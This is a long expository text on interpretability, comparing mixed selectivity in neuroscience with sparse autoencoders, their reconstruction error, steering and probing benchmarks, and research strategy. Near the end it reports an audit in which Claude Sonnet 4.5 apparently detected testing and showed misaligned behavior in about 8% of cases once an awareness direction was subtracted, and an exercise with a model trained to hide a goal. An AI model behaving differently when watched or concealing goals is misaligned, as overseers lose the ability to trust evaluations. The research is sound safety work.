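Cells A and B each have an average firing rate of 6 whether the reward is on the left or the right, so plotting either cell's average rate against the side of the reward gives a flat line. But anyone who sees both cells' rates on a single trial can tell the side, because the rates are equal only when the reward is on the left.

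A simple downstream neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, can't use this information without input from a third cell. Suppose cell C fires at 10 if both cues are black and at 2 otherwise. Then A + B − 2C is 0 whenever the cues match and 8 whenever they differ, so a threshold of 4 separates left from right.

Cell C would look strange on a tuning curve because its response to a black first cue depends on the second cue. Neuroscientists call this nonlinear mixed selectivity, which means that the cell responds to several variables and its response is not just the sum of their separate effects. With cells A and B alone, a linear classifier can sort the four kinds of trial into two groups in 14 of the 16 possible ways. With cell C added, it can sort them in all 16.

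### Mixed selectivity in monkeys

Mattia Rigotti, Fusi and colleagues showed in 2013 that the prefrontal cortex has many cells like C. They analyzed recordings of 237 neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. The first picture showed one of four objects, and the second showed one of the remaining three. In some blocks of trials the monkeys then judged whether a new sequence matched the old one (recognition), and in others they picked out the two objects in the right order (recall). This gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

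Many neurons responded to combinations of task variables. For example, one fired when a certain object came first, and it fired more strongly in recognition blocks than in recall blocks.

To find out whether the mixtures carried information, the team removed the kind of selectivity that a tuning curve measures. For each neuron, they added noise that made its average response the same in both tasks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. They then trained a linear decoder to read the task from all the neurons together. Before the noise was added, accuracy had peaked at close to 100%. With the noise added, accuracy began at chance but rose well above chance as the trial went on and the monkeys had more to remember. It also improved as the decoder read more neurons. The decoder could still identify both objects after the same procedure.

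They also estimated the dimensionality of the activity, meaning how many independent axes it takes to describe the patterns for all the conditions. There are 2²⁴ ways, or about 16.8 million, to sort 24 conditions into two groups. If a linear classifier can carry out N of them, the estimated dimensionality is

$$d = \log_2 N$$

Simulated neurons that each responded to one variable gave fewer than 8 dimensions, or at most a few hundred sortings. The recorded neurons reached the maximum of 24. This result depends partly on an assumption, because the team had too few neurons and created more by swapping the object labels in real recordings.

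Most importantly, the dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct recall trials and fell sharply on error trials. A decoder could still identify both objects on the error trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them. The drop disappeared when the researchers removed the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, but not when they removed the linear part. The nonlinear part, which physiologists had found hardest to interpret, was therefore the part that predicted whether the animal would succeed.

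Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, suggest that the classifier may have failed because the neurons became noisier, rather than because a dimension disappeared. Animals sometimes make errors because they are exploring, and exploring makes neural activity noisier. Rigotti and colleagues had checked that changes in the variability of single neurons did not explain their result, which answers part of this objection. The evidence is also only a correlation, since nobody lowered the dimensionality to see whether the monkeys would then fail.

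A later experiment in mice, with a task much like the two-cue example, showed a similar pattern. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that cells in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the reward's direction on error trials than on correct trials, even though the mice had seen the same cues.

### The population as a unit

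Such results encouraged the view that the population, not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation. Saxena and Cunningham called this view the population doctrine in 2019. Ebitz and Hayden trace the idea to Donald Hebb's cell assemblies in the 1940s, but they consider the shared set of concepts and methods new.

The basic concept is the state space, which has one axis for each neuron. If three neurons fire at 5, 12 and 3 spikes a second, the population is at the point (5, 12, 3). Researchers can then look for a direction in this space along which activity changes with something such as the animal's attention. Neurons with no clear tuning of their own can contribute to that direction.

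Studying populations of neurons has led to findings that studying single neurons probably would not have. In a region of the monkey's brain that recognizes objects, the direction of the population's activity identifies the object. Jaegle and colleagues found that the magnitude of that activity predicts how well the monkey will remember the object later. Ebitz and Hayden doubt that anyone studying single neurons would have added together the activity of cells that prefer different objects. Another team used a population measure of attention to predict whether a monkey would notice a subtle change on each trial.

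Analyzing populations of neurons can also lead to wrong conclusions. Researchers can decode the value of an option from many brain regions, but Ebitz and Hayden warn that the signal may be a by-product of making a choice.

Some single neurons are also easy to interpret. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. The patients saw only about a hundred pictures, so the neuron may also have responded to things they weren't shown, but it clearly didn't respond to a random mixture of things.

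Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, found distinct groups of neurons in the frontal cortex, where mixed selectivity is supposed to be strongest. Their rats smelled a mixture of two odors and went left or right depending on which was stronger. One side gave a larger reward, and which side did so switched every 80 trials, so the best strategy was to follow the smell when sure of it and otherwise choose the larger reward. According to a Japanese press release about the study, the neurons fell into nine groups. The groups matched quantities in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence and the size of the reward. Neurons that send signals to the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, carried a single overall value that combined these quantities.

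*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* reports similar groups in primates. But in a much broader survey, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues analyzed more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex and rarely found distinct groups within a region, except in primary sensory areas.

Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, distinguish two ways that neurons can each respond to several variables. The neurons may fall into groups whose members mix the variables in the same way, or every neuron may have its own mixture. They add that it is still unclear how best to test for mixed selectivity experimentally. What single-neuron research left unexplained was therefore good evidence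 that neurons are not enough, but it did not show that they are never the right unit.

### What an SAE's error costs

Neuroscientists have begun to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on mixed neurons. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes one that separates the responses of dopamine neurons into a part for an event's value and a part for its salience, and asks whether such components are the true ones. One way to approach this question is to examine what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

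In a language model, researchers can measure the damage by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and letting the model continue. They record the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a certain and correct prediction gives 0. Many papers then report the share of loss recovered:

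$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{SAE}}{L_{zero} - L_{model}}$$

Here L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is the loss with the activations set to zero.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% by this measure. But the measure compares the SAE's reconstruction with setting the residual stream to zero, which wrecks a model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

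The two figures are compatible because loss falls more and more slowly as training compute grows. Suppose a family of models follows the rule

$$L(C) = 1.5 + 0.5\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-0.1}$$

where C₀ is the compute used for the full model, which has a loss of 2.0. Suppose also that setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 9.2. Solving the rule for C gives the equivalent compute for any loss.

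| Loss with the SAE | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.05 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 2.13 | 98.2% | 10% |
| 2.30 | 95.8% | 0.9% |
| 2.60 | 91.7% | 0.04% |

These numbers are invented, but the third row matches both GPT-4 figures. Here, a drop of only 2.4 percentage points in what the SAE recovers, from 98.2% to 95.8%, sets the model back by another factor of ten.

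Outsiders often can't calculate equivalent compute because they don't know the losses of smaller models from the same family. The 10% figure also doesn't mean that the SAE found a tenth of GPT-4's features, or that the damaged model behaves like one trained with a tenth of the compute. It describes only one layer, and an explanation that runs through many layers would need an SAE or something similar at each, so the errors could add up.

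### Whether the error goes away

A large error would matter less if bigger SAEs steadily removed it. Gao and colleagues found that error fell as they added latents, but the best-fitting curves leveled off above zero. Their formula for GPT-4 implies that an SAE with 16 million latents, 128 of them active, leaves about 23% of the variance unexplained. Adding more latents while keeping 128 active would never reduce this below about 18%. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain noise or other kinds of structure that no list of sparse directions would capture efficiently.

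*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to measure how much of this error a linear formula could predict from the original activations.

Suppose an SAE reproduces one activation, h₁, but leaves out another, h₂. Its error is h₂, which a linear formula can predict perfectly, and a larger SAE could remove the error by learning one more direction. Suppose instead that the error is h₁ × h₂, where each activation is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. No linear formula in h₁ and h₂ can predict any of this error, for the same reason that neither cell A nor cell B alone revealed the side of the reward.

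Linear formulas predicted between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers of Gemma, this predictable part shrank as SAEs grew, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same size when the number of active latents was fixed. In some other layers, the nonlinear part shrank a little. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the nonlinear part really differed from the linear part. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were somewhat less interpretable. Both differences are modest. Better evidence came from a slower, more careful method of choosing which latents to activate. This method reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder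 was probably not the cause of the nonlinear part.

The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. The outputs of SAEs on earlier components of the model also predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear part, so at least some of it is not noise.

An earlier argument that SAE errors are special has held up less well. Wes Gurnee found that these errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size. Engels and colleagues report that later work found no such gap when the random changes pointed from one real activation toward another, which shows that a residual needs a fair baseline as much as a unit does.

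The tests on synthetic features already showed that a small reconstruction error doesn't prove that the latents are right. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* adds evidence from training. In a small transformer that did modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the latents kept becoming more similar across random seeds for more than 1,000 passes.

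### Circles and curves

Researchers have identified some of the structure that single directions miss. In another 2024 paper, Joshua Engels and other colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle. This makes it easy to work out which day comes two days after Monday, because a model can move two-sevenths of the way around the circle. When the researchers moved the represented day to a different point on the circle, the models' answers changed accordingly.

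A single direction can't represent a circle. With Monday at 0 degrees and the other days 51.4 degrees apart, the horizontal position of each day is the cosine of its angle:

| Day | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

The horizontal direction doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday, or Thursday from Friday. The vertical direction separates all three pairs, but neither direction alone represents the day of the week, so the natural unit is the plane that contains both.

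An SAE could give each day its own latent and reconstruct the circle perfectly, but the list of latents would leave out the order of the days, which the model uses for the calculation. SAEs were still useful, because the researchers found circles by grouping latents with similar directions.

Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described a more elaborate case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model keeps a count of the characters in the current line, and it represents the counts along a curve that winds through several dimensions. This curve is a manifold, a general term for curves, surfaces and similar shapes in more dimensions. Attention heads rotate it against a similar curve for the line width, which lets the model detect when the end of the line is near.

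Each latent in this model covered one piece of the curve and was active over a range of counts. Anthropic's researchers regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but they could explain the calculation more simply using the curve. A list of separate latents doesn't show that they belong together, even though nothing was wrong with any particular latent.

### Units that are products

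Circular and curved features can still fit the assumption that a model adds features together. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that a model can't represent a sentence just by adding its word vectors, because the sum is the same in any order. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), the two nouns add up to (4, 3) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

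They propose that models first combine each word, called a filler, with its role in the sentence. The combination is a tensor product, a table in which every number in the filler's vector multiplies every number in the role's vector. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the nouns in the two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

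The first column holds the subject and the second holds the object, so the sentences now differ. With less convenient role vectors, every entry would mix the subject and the object, but a linear formula could still separate them.

To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to the activations of small networks and seven large language models, then replaced the real activations with its output. The networks' behavior changed little. The equation also worked for combinations absent from the data used to fit it, such as "scientist" as a subject.

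They could also edit the roles. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the role of subject's adjective to the role of object's adjective, and the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The product of a filler and a role therefore passed the kind of causal test that researchers apply to single directions.

An SAE could imitate this with a separate latent for each pair, such as "cats as subject". But 10,000 words in 20 roles would need 200,000 latents, while the equation needs 10,020 vectors and a shared rule for combining them. The separate latents would also give no reason to expect success with "scientist" as a subject. The "blue square" latent had the same problem, but here adding the basic units together would not solve it.

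The method requires researchers to propose the roles in advance, so a good fit doesn't rule out other ways of dividing up a sentence. Much of what language models do has no obvious fillers and roles.

### When a residual counts against the unit

Every description leaves something out. In the nineteenth century, Uranus and Mercury both strayed slightly from their predicted orbits. Astronomers explained Uranus's deviation by proposing another planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury and searched for decades for a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit. Both deviations had a clear pattern, so the difference was not in their structure but in whether adding another planet could explain them.

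A researcher can first check whether the residual shrinks as they add more units of the same kind. A smaller SAE reconstructed the phrase "make sure" badly, but a larger one had a latent for it, so the smaller SAE was just missing a unit. The nonlinear error in the middle layers of Gemma looks more like the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, although an SAE that no one has tried might still remove it. Researchers should also weigh the reduction in error against the added complexity. If each new latent covers only one more combination or one more stretch of a curve, the error can shrink toward zero while the description gets worse.

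If the residual does not shrink, researchers can use its structure to decide what to try next. Pure noise calls for better measurement, if anything. A residual that is predictable from other parts of the system, or that recurs in the same places, contains something the current units miss. The best demonstration is a new unit that captures what was missed and also works on cases researchers did not use to find that unit, as the role-filler equation did with "scientist".

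Whether to worry about what the unit leaves out also depends on the behavior the researcher wants to explain. The monkeys' mixed responses mattered because they predicted success at the task. For an SAE, an equivalent test is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see whether the behavior persists. If it doesn't, the researcher can add back parts of the error to find which ones restore it. Average loss is a poor substitute for this test because a behavior that appears in one document in 10,000 hardly affects it.

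Whether the residual matters depends on what the latents are used for. Someone who uses a latent to find French messages can ignore what the SAE fails to reconstruct, as long as the latent finds them. But someone who claims that a model has no hidden goal because none of its latents represents one has to account for the residual, since the goal could be there.

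## Judging repairs and practical results

Every research program runs into results that count against it, and its supporters usually respond with a repair. They redesign an instrument, add a condition to a claim or redefine the unit. It would help to know, while the work is still going on, whether a repair is rescuing a good unit or only prolonging work on a bad one.

### Progressive and degenerating programs

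Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a research program's repairs in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He held that a program has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they will change when a prediction fails. In research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the core might be the claim that networks represent features as directions and that training for sparsity can find them. The belt would include the type of penalty, the number of latents and the way researchers label them.

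Lakatos called a program progressive if its changes predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. A program is degenerating if its changes only accommodate known facts.

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend pressed the standard objection that the distinction comes with no time limit. A degenerating program might recover next year, so nobody can say when to give up on it. Lakatos discussed a program that took a century to recover. In 1815 William Prout suggested that all atoms are built from hydrogen, which implies that atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's is about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, but purer chlorine gave the same atomic weight, and by 1890 the program looked hopeless. In the twentieth century scientists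 found that natural chlorine is about 76% atoms of weight 35 and 24% atoms of weight 37, which average 35.5. Chemists had been weighing a mixture that no chemical method could separate, so their unit was too coarse.

Lakatos accepted that a research program can be judged conclusively only in hindsight. He thought a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating program if they admitted its poor record. But a researcher can keep that record in real time by checking whether each repair predicted something its inventors didn't already know, and whether it helped on a task that nobody had used to tune it. For instance, the idea that the serotonin transporter gene matters only under stress predicted something new, but the prediction failed in the largest samples.

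### Redesigning the sparse autoencoder

The original SAE had a known side effect, called shrinkage. In the earlier example, a latent with strength 5 reconstructed the activations (3, 4) perfectly, for a loss of 0.5. A strength of 4.95 gives a squared error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.495, so the loss is slightly lower, at 0.4975. In general, if a single latent has true strength a and the SAE reports z, the loss is

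$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. Training therefore makes active latents too weak. Several of the redesigns of 2024 addressed this fault, and others addressed problems that researchers discovered later.

| Design | Fault | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gated (May 2024) | Shrinkage | One part of the encoder decides whether a latent is active, and another decides how strongly |
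| TopK (June 2024) | Shrinkage, and poor control over how many latents are active | The SAE keeps the k most active latents and needs no penalty |
| JumpReLU (July 2024) | Shrinkage, and faint activations that mean little | Each latent has a learned threshold, and values above it pass through unchanged |
| BatchTopK (July 2024) | TopK uses as many latents on simple inputs as on complicated ones | The limit applies to a batch of inputs, not to each one |
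| Matryoshka (December 2024) | Splitting and absorption | The first group of latents must reconstruct the activations without the rest, which keeps it general |
| Transcoder (2024) | An SAE describes activations but not how the model computes them | The latents predict an MLP's output from its input |
| Crosscoder (2024) | The same concept gets a separate latent in every layer | One latent can read from and write to several layers |

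Most of these changes achieved their immediate aim. Newer SAEs reconstruct activations better with the same number of active latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they had also become more useful. It compared eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024, using 16 latents at a time to classify text in tasks such as telling front-page headlines from others. Later designs did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by Kantamneni and Engels, reports that newer designs also don't consistently do better on most of the practical tasks in SAEBench, a standard set of tests.

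One repair, BatchTopK, may even have made things worse. It relaxed TopK's strict limit but recovered far fewer of the known features in the synthetic data. Matryoshka did no better than BatchTopK overall. Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka recovered slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

A repair can also create a new fault. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have some latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens and often make no sense to a reader. JumpReLU's usual penalty can't prevent this because it only counts active latents. Ten latents that are each active on 10% of tokens receive the same penalty as one that is always active and nine that never are, since on average one latent is active either way. The team added a penalty on squared frequencies, which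 is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. This removed most of the overactive latents. Reconstruction got slightly worse, and interpretability stayed the same or improved a little.

A commenter on the team's post asked how anyone knew that those latents were a fault. The commenter suggested that they might be the axes of a multidimensional feature, like the circle of weekdays, and that breaking them up could raise the interpretability score while making the list less accurate. The team agreed that this was plausible.

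Two of the redesigns have a better record. Smith and colleagues thought Matryoshka SAEs had made substantial progress on absorption, although they were designed to fix that fault. Transcoders came closer than SAEs to the known neurons of the Sparse Transformer, in a test developed after transcoders were invented.

### Steering

One practical use for a latent is steering, which means raising its activation to push a model toward a topic. In 2024 Anthropic publicized this technique with a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the technique with simpler ways to get the same result.

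The researchers used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from a public list of labels for SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly stood for it. For methods that needed examples, a language model wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and they added 72 that did not.

The first task was to detect the concept in new text. The score was the probability that a method ranked a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The second task was to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 made the score 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 would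 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
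| SAE latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Much of the SAE's failure at detection came from its labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the examples to choose a latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but counting words did equally well without looking inside the model. Choosing latents better did not improve steering. However, ReFT-r1, which also steers with a single direction per concept, scored more than three times as high as the SAE. The poor steering results are therefore evidence against these latents, or the way researchers chose them, and not against directions as a unit.

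Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels were partly to blame. A language model had written them, and they tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept the same family of SAEs and replaced the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. A latent active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They required at least 50 posts per tag, filtered out latents with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

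On several forums, the relabeled latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. In one example of good steering, the model had its "alcohol" latent turned up. It correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5 out of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

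The method was tuned on one layer and seven forums, and it gave broadly similar results on another layer and the other four forums. This is good evidence that it works on tasks it wasn't tuned for. But it did not carry over to another model, Llama-3.1-8B, which it could not steer well.

The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs, because the LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts and the new concepts were probably easier. Prompting scored higher on the new tags than on the old labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the latents that best matched a tag, whereas AxBench sampled from the whole list. Anyone with thousands of tagged posts could calculate a difference in means directly from them, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not try this.

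Their more convincing result is that the filter for influence on the output hardly mattered, because latents chosen only for responding to a topic usually also pushed the model toward it. Together with the improvement from new labels, this suggests that a measurement problem led AxBench to underestimate the better latents, but it doesn't show that the typical latent is a good unit.

### Classifying text

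Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions where SAEs should have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe uses all of a layer's activations, so with little data it can fit chance patterns. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to do this.

They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and, for each, chose up to 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers. They compared probes trained on these latents with five standard methods applied directly to Gemma-2-9B's activations. For each task, they used separate validation data to choose the best method, first without the SAE probes and then with them, and checked whether adding the probes improved the test results. Choosing the method by its test results would have overstated the SAE's benefit, since one of many attempts can score best by chance.

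With plenty of data, the SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. They also brought no overall benefit when there were as few as two training examples or when one answer was much more common than the other. When the researchers corrupted up to half of the training labels, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

SAE probes often did worse when the test examples differed from the training examples. One latent recognized the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on a French translation of the text. It did not respond to the French phrase. The latent may still be a real part of the model, but "living room" is too broad a name for it.

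The study also shows how a weak comparison can make a repair look successful. Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones if they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Once they could also use the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

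### Google DeepMind changes course

Smith and colleagues tested the same idea on a safety problem, detecting users who want help with something harmful. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. The new test set had different jailbreaks from the training data and also had harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous question.

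The team expected a probe on a few SAE latents to do better on the new jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe, but the linear probe scored above 0.999 on them. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data, and one on about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

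To test whether the SAE had lost the information, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with a probe trained on the original activations, it scored 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.048 lower on new kinds. Some of the information the task needed was therefore in the residual, but the reconstruction kept most of it. Small sets of latents therefore probably did poorly in large part because the SAE had spread the information over many latents.

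In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described scaling up SAEs and doing basic research on them as its two main goals. After these results it made SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues stressed that one failed task would not have been enough to justify the change. Other groups had found SAEs disappointing for steering models and making them forget dangerous knowledge, and researchers kept finding faults such as absorption. The clear successes came mostly from narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

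In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change in the team's approach. The team gave up the aim of fully reverse-engineering networks in favor of "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measuring progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task has a clear result and stands in for the real goal. The team regretted spending much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error, because nobody knew how low the error had to be before an SAE became useful.

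*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for testing methods on concrete safety goals. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behavior, partly because the model could detect that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, misaligned behavior appeared in about 8% of cases. SAE latents did no better than a simple steering direction.

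One critic of the announcement replied that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, least of all within ten years. The team conceded that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did. This dispute is about how researchers should spend their time. A team could have good reasons to stop working on SAEs even if it believed some future version would find a network's real features.

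### The case for discovery

Defenders of SAEs reply that these contests don't test the main strength of SAEs, which is producing a list of candidates without a researcher specifying what to look for. A linear probe can only find what a researcher already knows to look for. Google DeepMind's team agrees that SAEs are best at this kind of discovery, and there are several documented cases of it.

While preparing their data on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by using punctuation. They removed this difference from the data, which probably also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAE.

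In a 2025 auditing exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs. Anthropic researchers also used the latents of a cross-layer transcoder to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, and found that it often picks a rhyming word before it starts the line. When they suppressed the latent for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. This evidence of planning is the kind of new fact Lakatos had in mind, because the researchers had expected to find no planning, and the intervention could have failed.

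Simpler methods have since matched some of these discoveries. Sam Marks, who worked on the auditing exercise, notes that searching the training data by meaning also did well. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that exposed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, then found that an ordinary probe could too. But an outside auditor may not have the training data to search. The probing study's lead authors also say that the SAE made such problems much easier to notice, and that their simpler method might miss the second or third most important pattern.

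Marks sees more value in another use, where researchers know what is wrong with a model but have no data that isolates it. He and his colleagues had a classifier that relied on gender to guess people's professions from short biographies. They read the descriptions of its latents and switched off those related to gender, without any examples labeled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks takes this as a sign that the task was too easy, but he still thinks the approach could work where no such shortcut exists.

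Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar for text that differed from the training data. They had a language model rank the latents by relevance, based on their descriptions, then dropped the less relevant ones. This improved the score on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but recovered only a small part of the loss.

Discovery is harder to score than classification, so claiming that a research program aids discovery is a convenient way to defend it. To test that claim fairly, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a discovery, give other teams the same time with simpler tools, and count false leads as well as successes. The auditing exercise came closest to this.

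### Why practical failure is indirect evidence

Even a perfect list of a model's parts could do worse than other methods in these comparisons. Marks argues that the probing experiments mainly tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. They might not, even if every latent were a real feature.

Suppose harmful intent, as people judge it, is the sum of 100 independent features that vary equally, and each has its own perpendicular direction. A perfect SAE has one latent for each feature. A probe limited to 20 latents captures 20% of the variation in people's judgments, so its correlation with them is √0.2, or about 0.45. An ordinary linear probe can match the judgments exactly by learning a single direction, the sum of all 100. The SAE probe does worse, even though the SAE has found the right features, because harmful intent is a sum of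 many more features than the probe can use.

The model might also not represent the concept that people want to detect. It could instead represent a similar category of harmful requests, one that covers most of what people mean but also includes rude jokes. A latent that captured this category exactly would make mistakes on a human-labeled test that a probe trained on the human labels would avoid. The latent would still predict the model's behavior better than the probe.

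Practical success is indirect evidence that a program is studying the right unit, for similar reasons. SAEs whose directions were frozen at random values did nearly as well as ordinary ones on sparse probing, so a latent can be useful for a task without being one of the model's parts.

The failures still refute the claim that SAEs supply the concepts people need in a convenient form, which was a large part of their appeal. They are also evidence against the latents being real parts, to the extent that someone predicted success by assuming they were, as Smith and colleagues did. But the team members disagreed about how much to conclude from the result, and in hindsight they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should have been expected to win.

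A commenter on their post suggested a more direct test in which researchers predict the model's behavior instead of people's labels. For example, they could predict from the first half of a request whether the model will refuse it. The result would be evidence about the parts the model uses if a few latents predicted refusals better than an equal number of neurons or random directions, including on new kinds of requests, and if changing those latents changed the refusals.

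## Ruling out a false alarm: how neurons were abandoned and taken up again

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because they had decided neurons were the wrong unit. In 2026 several groups studied neurons again and found them much easier to work with than researchers had believed. The original signs of trouble were neurons that made no sense, circuits that were too large and descriptions that predicted little. But weak tools, an unfair comparison or a measurement in the wrong place can produce the same signs even when the unit is right.

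### The case against neurons

The case began with InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* described one of its neurons, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a circuit that seemed to explain how such mixtures arise. In that circuit, one layer had a neuron that detected cars, and the next layer seemed to spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The essay suggested that this saved neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers could still recover the car from the pattern across the dog neurons. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues gave this explanation a theoretical basis by showing that small artificial networks do store features in overlapping directions.

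In 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated the interpretability of neurons and SAE latents from their one-layer language model on a scale with a maximum of 14. They considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. SAE latents scored much higher.

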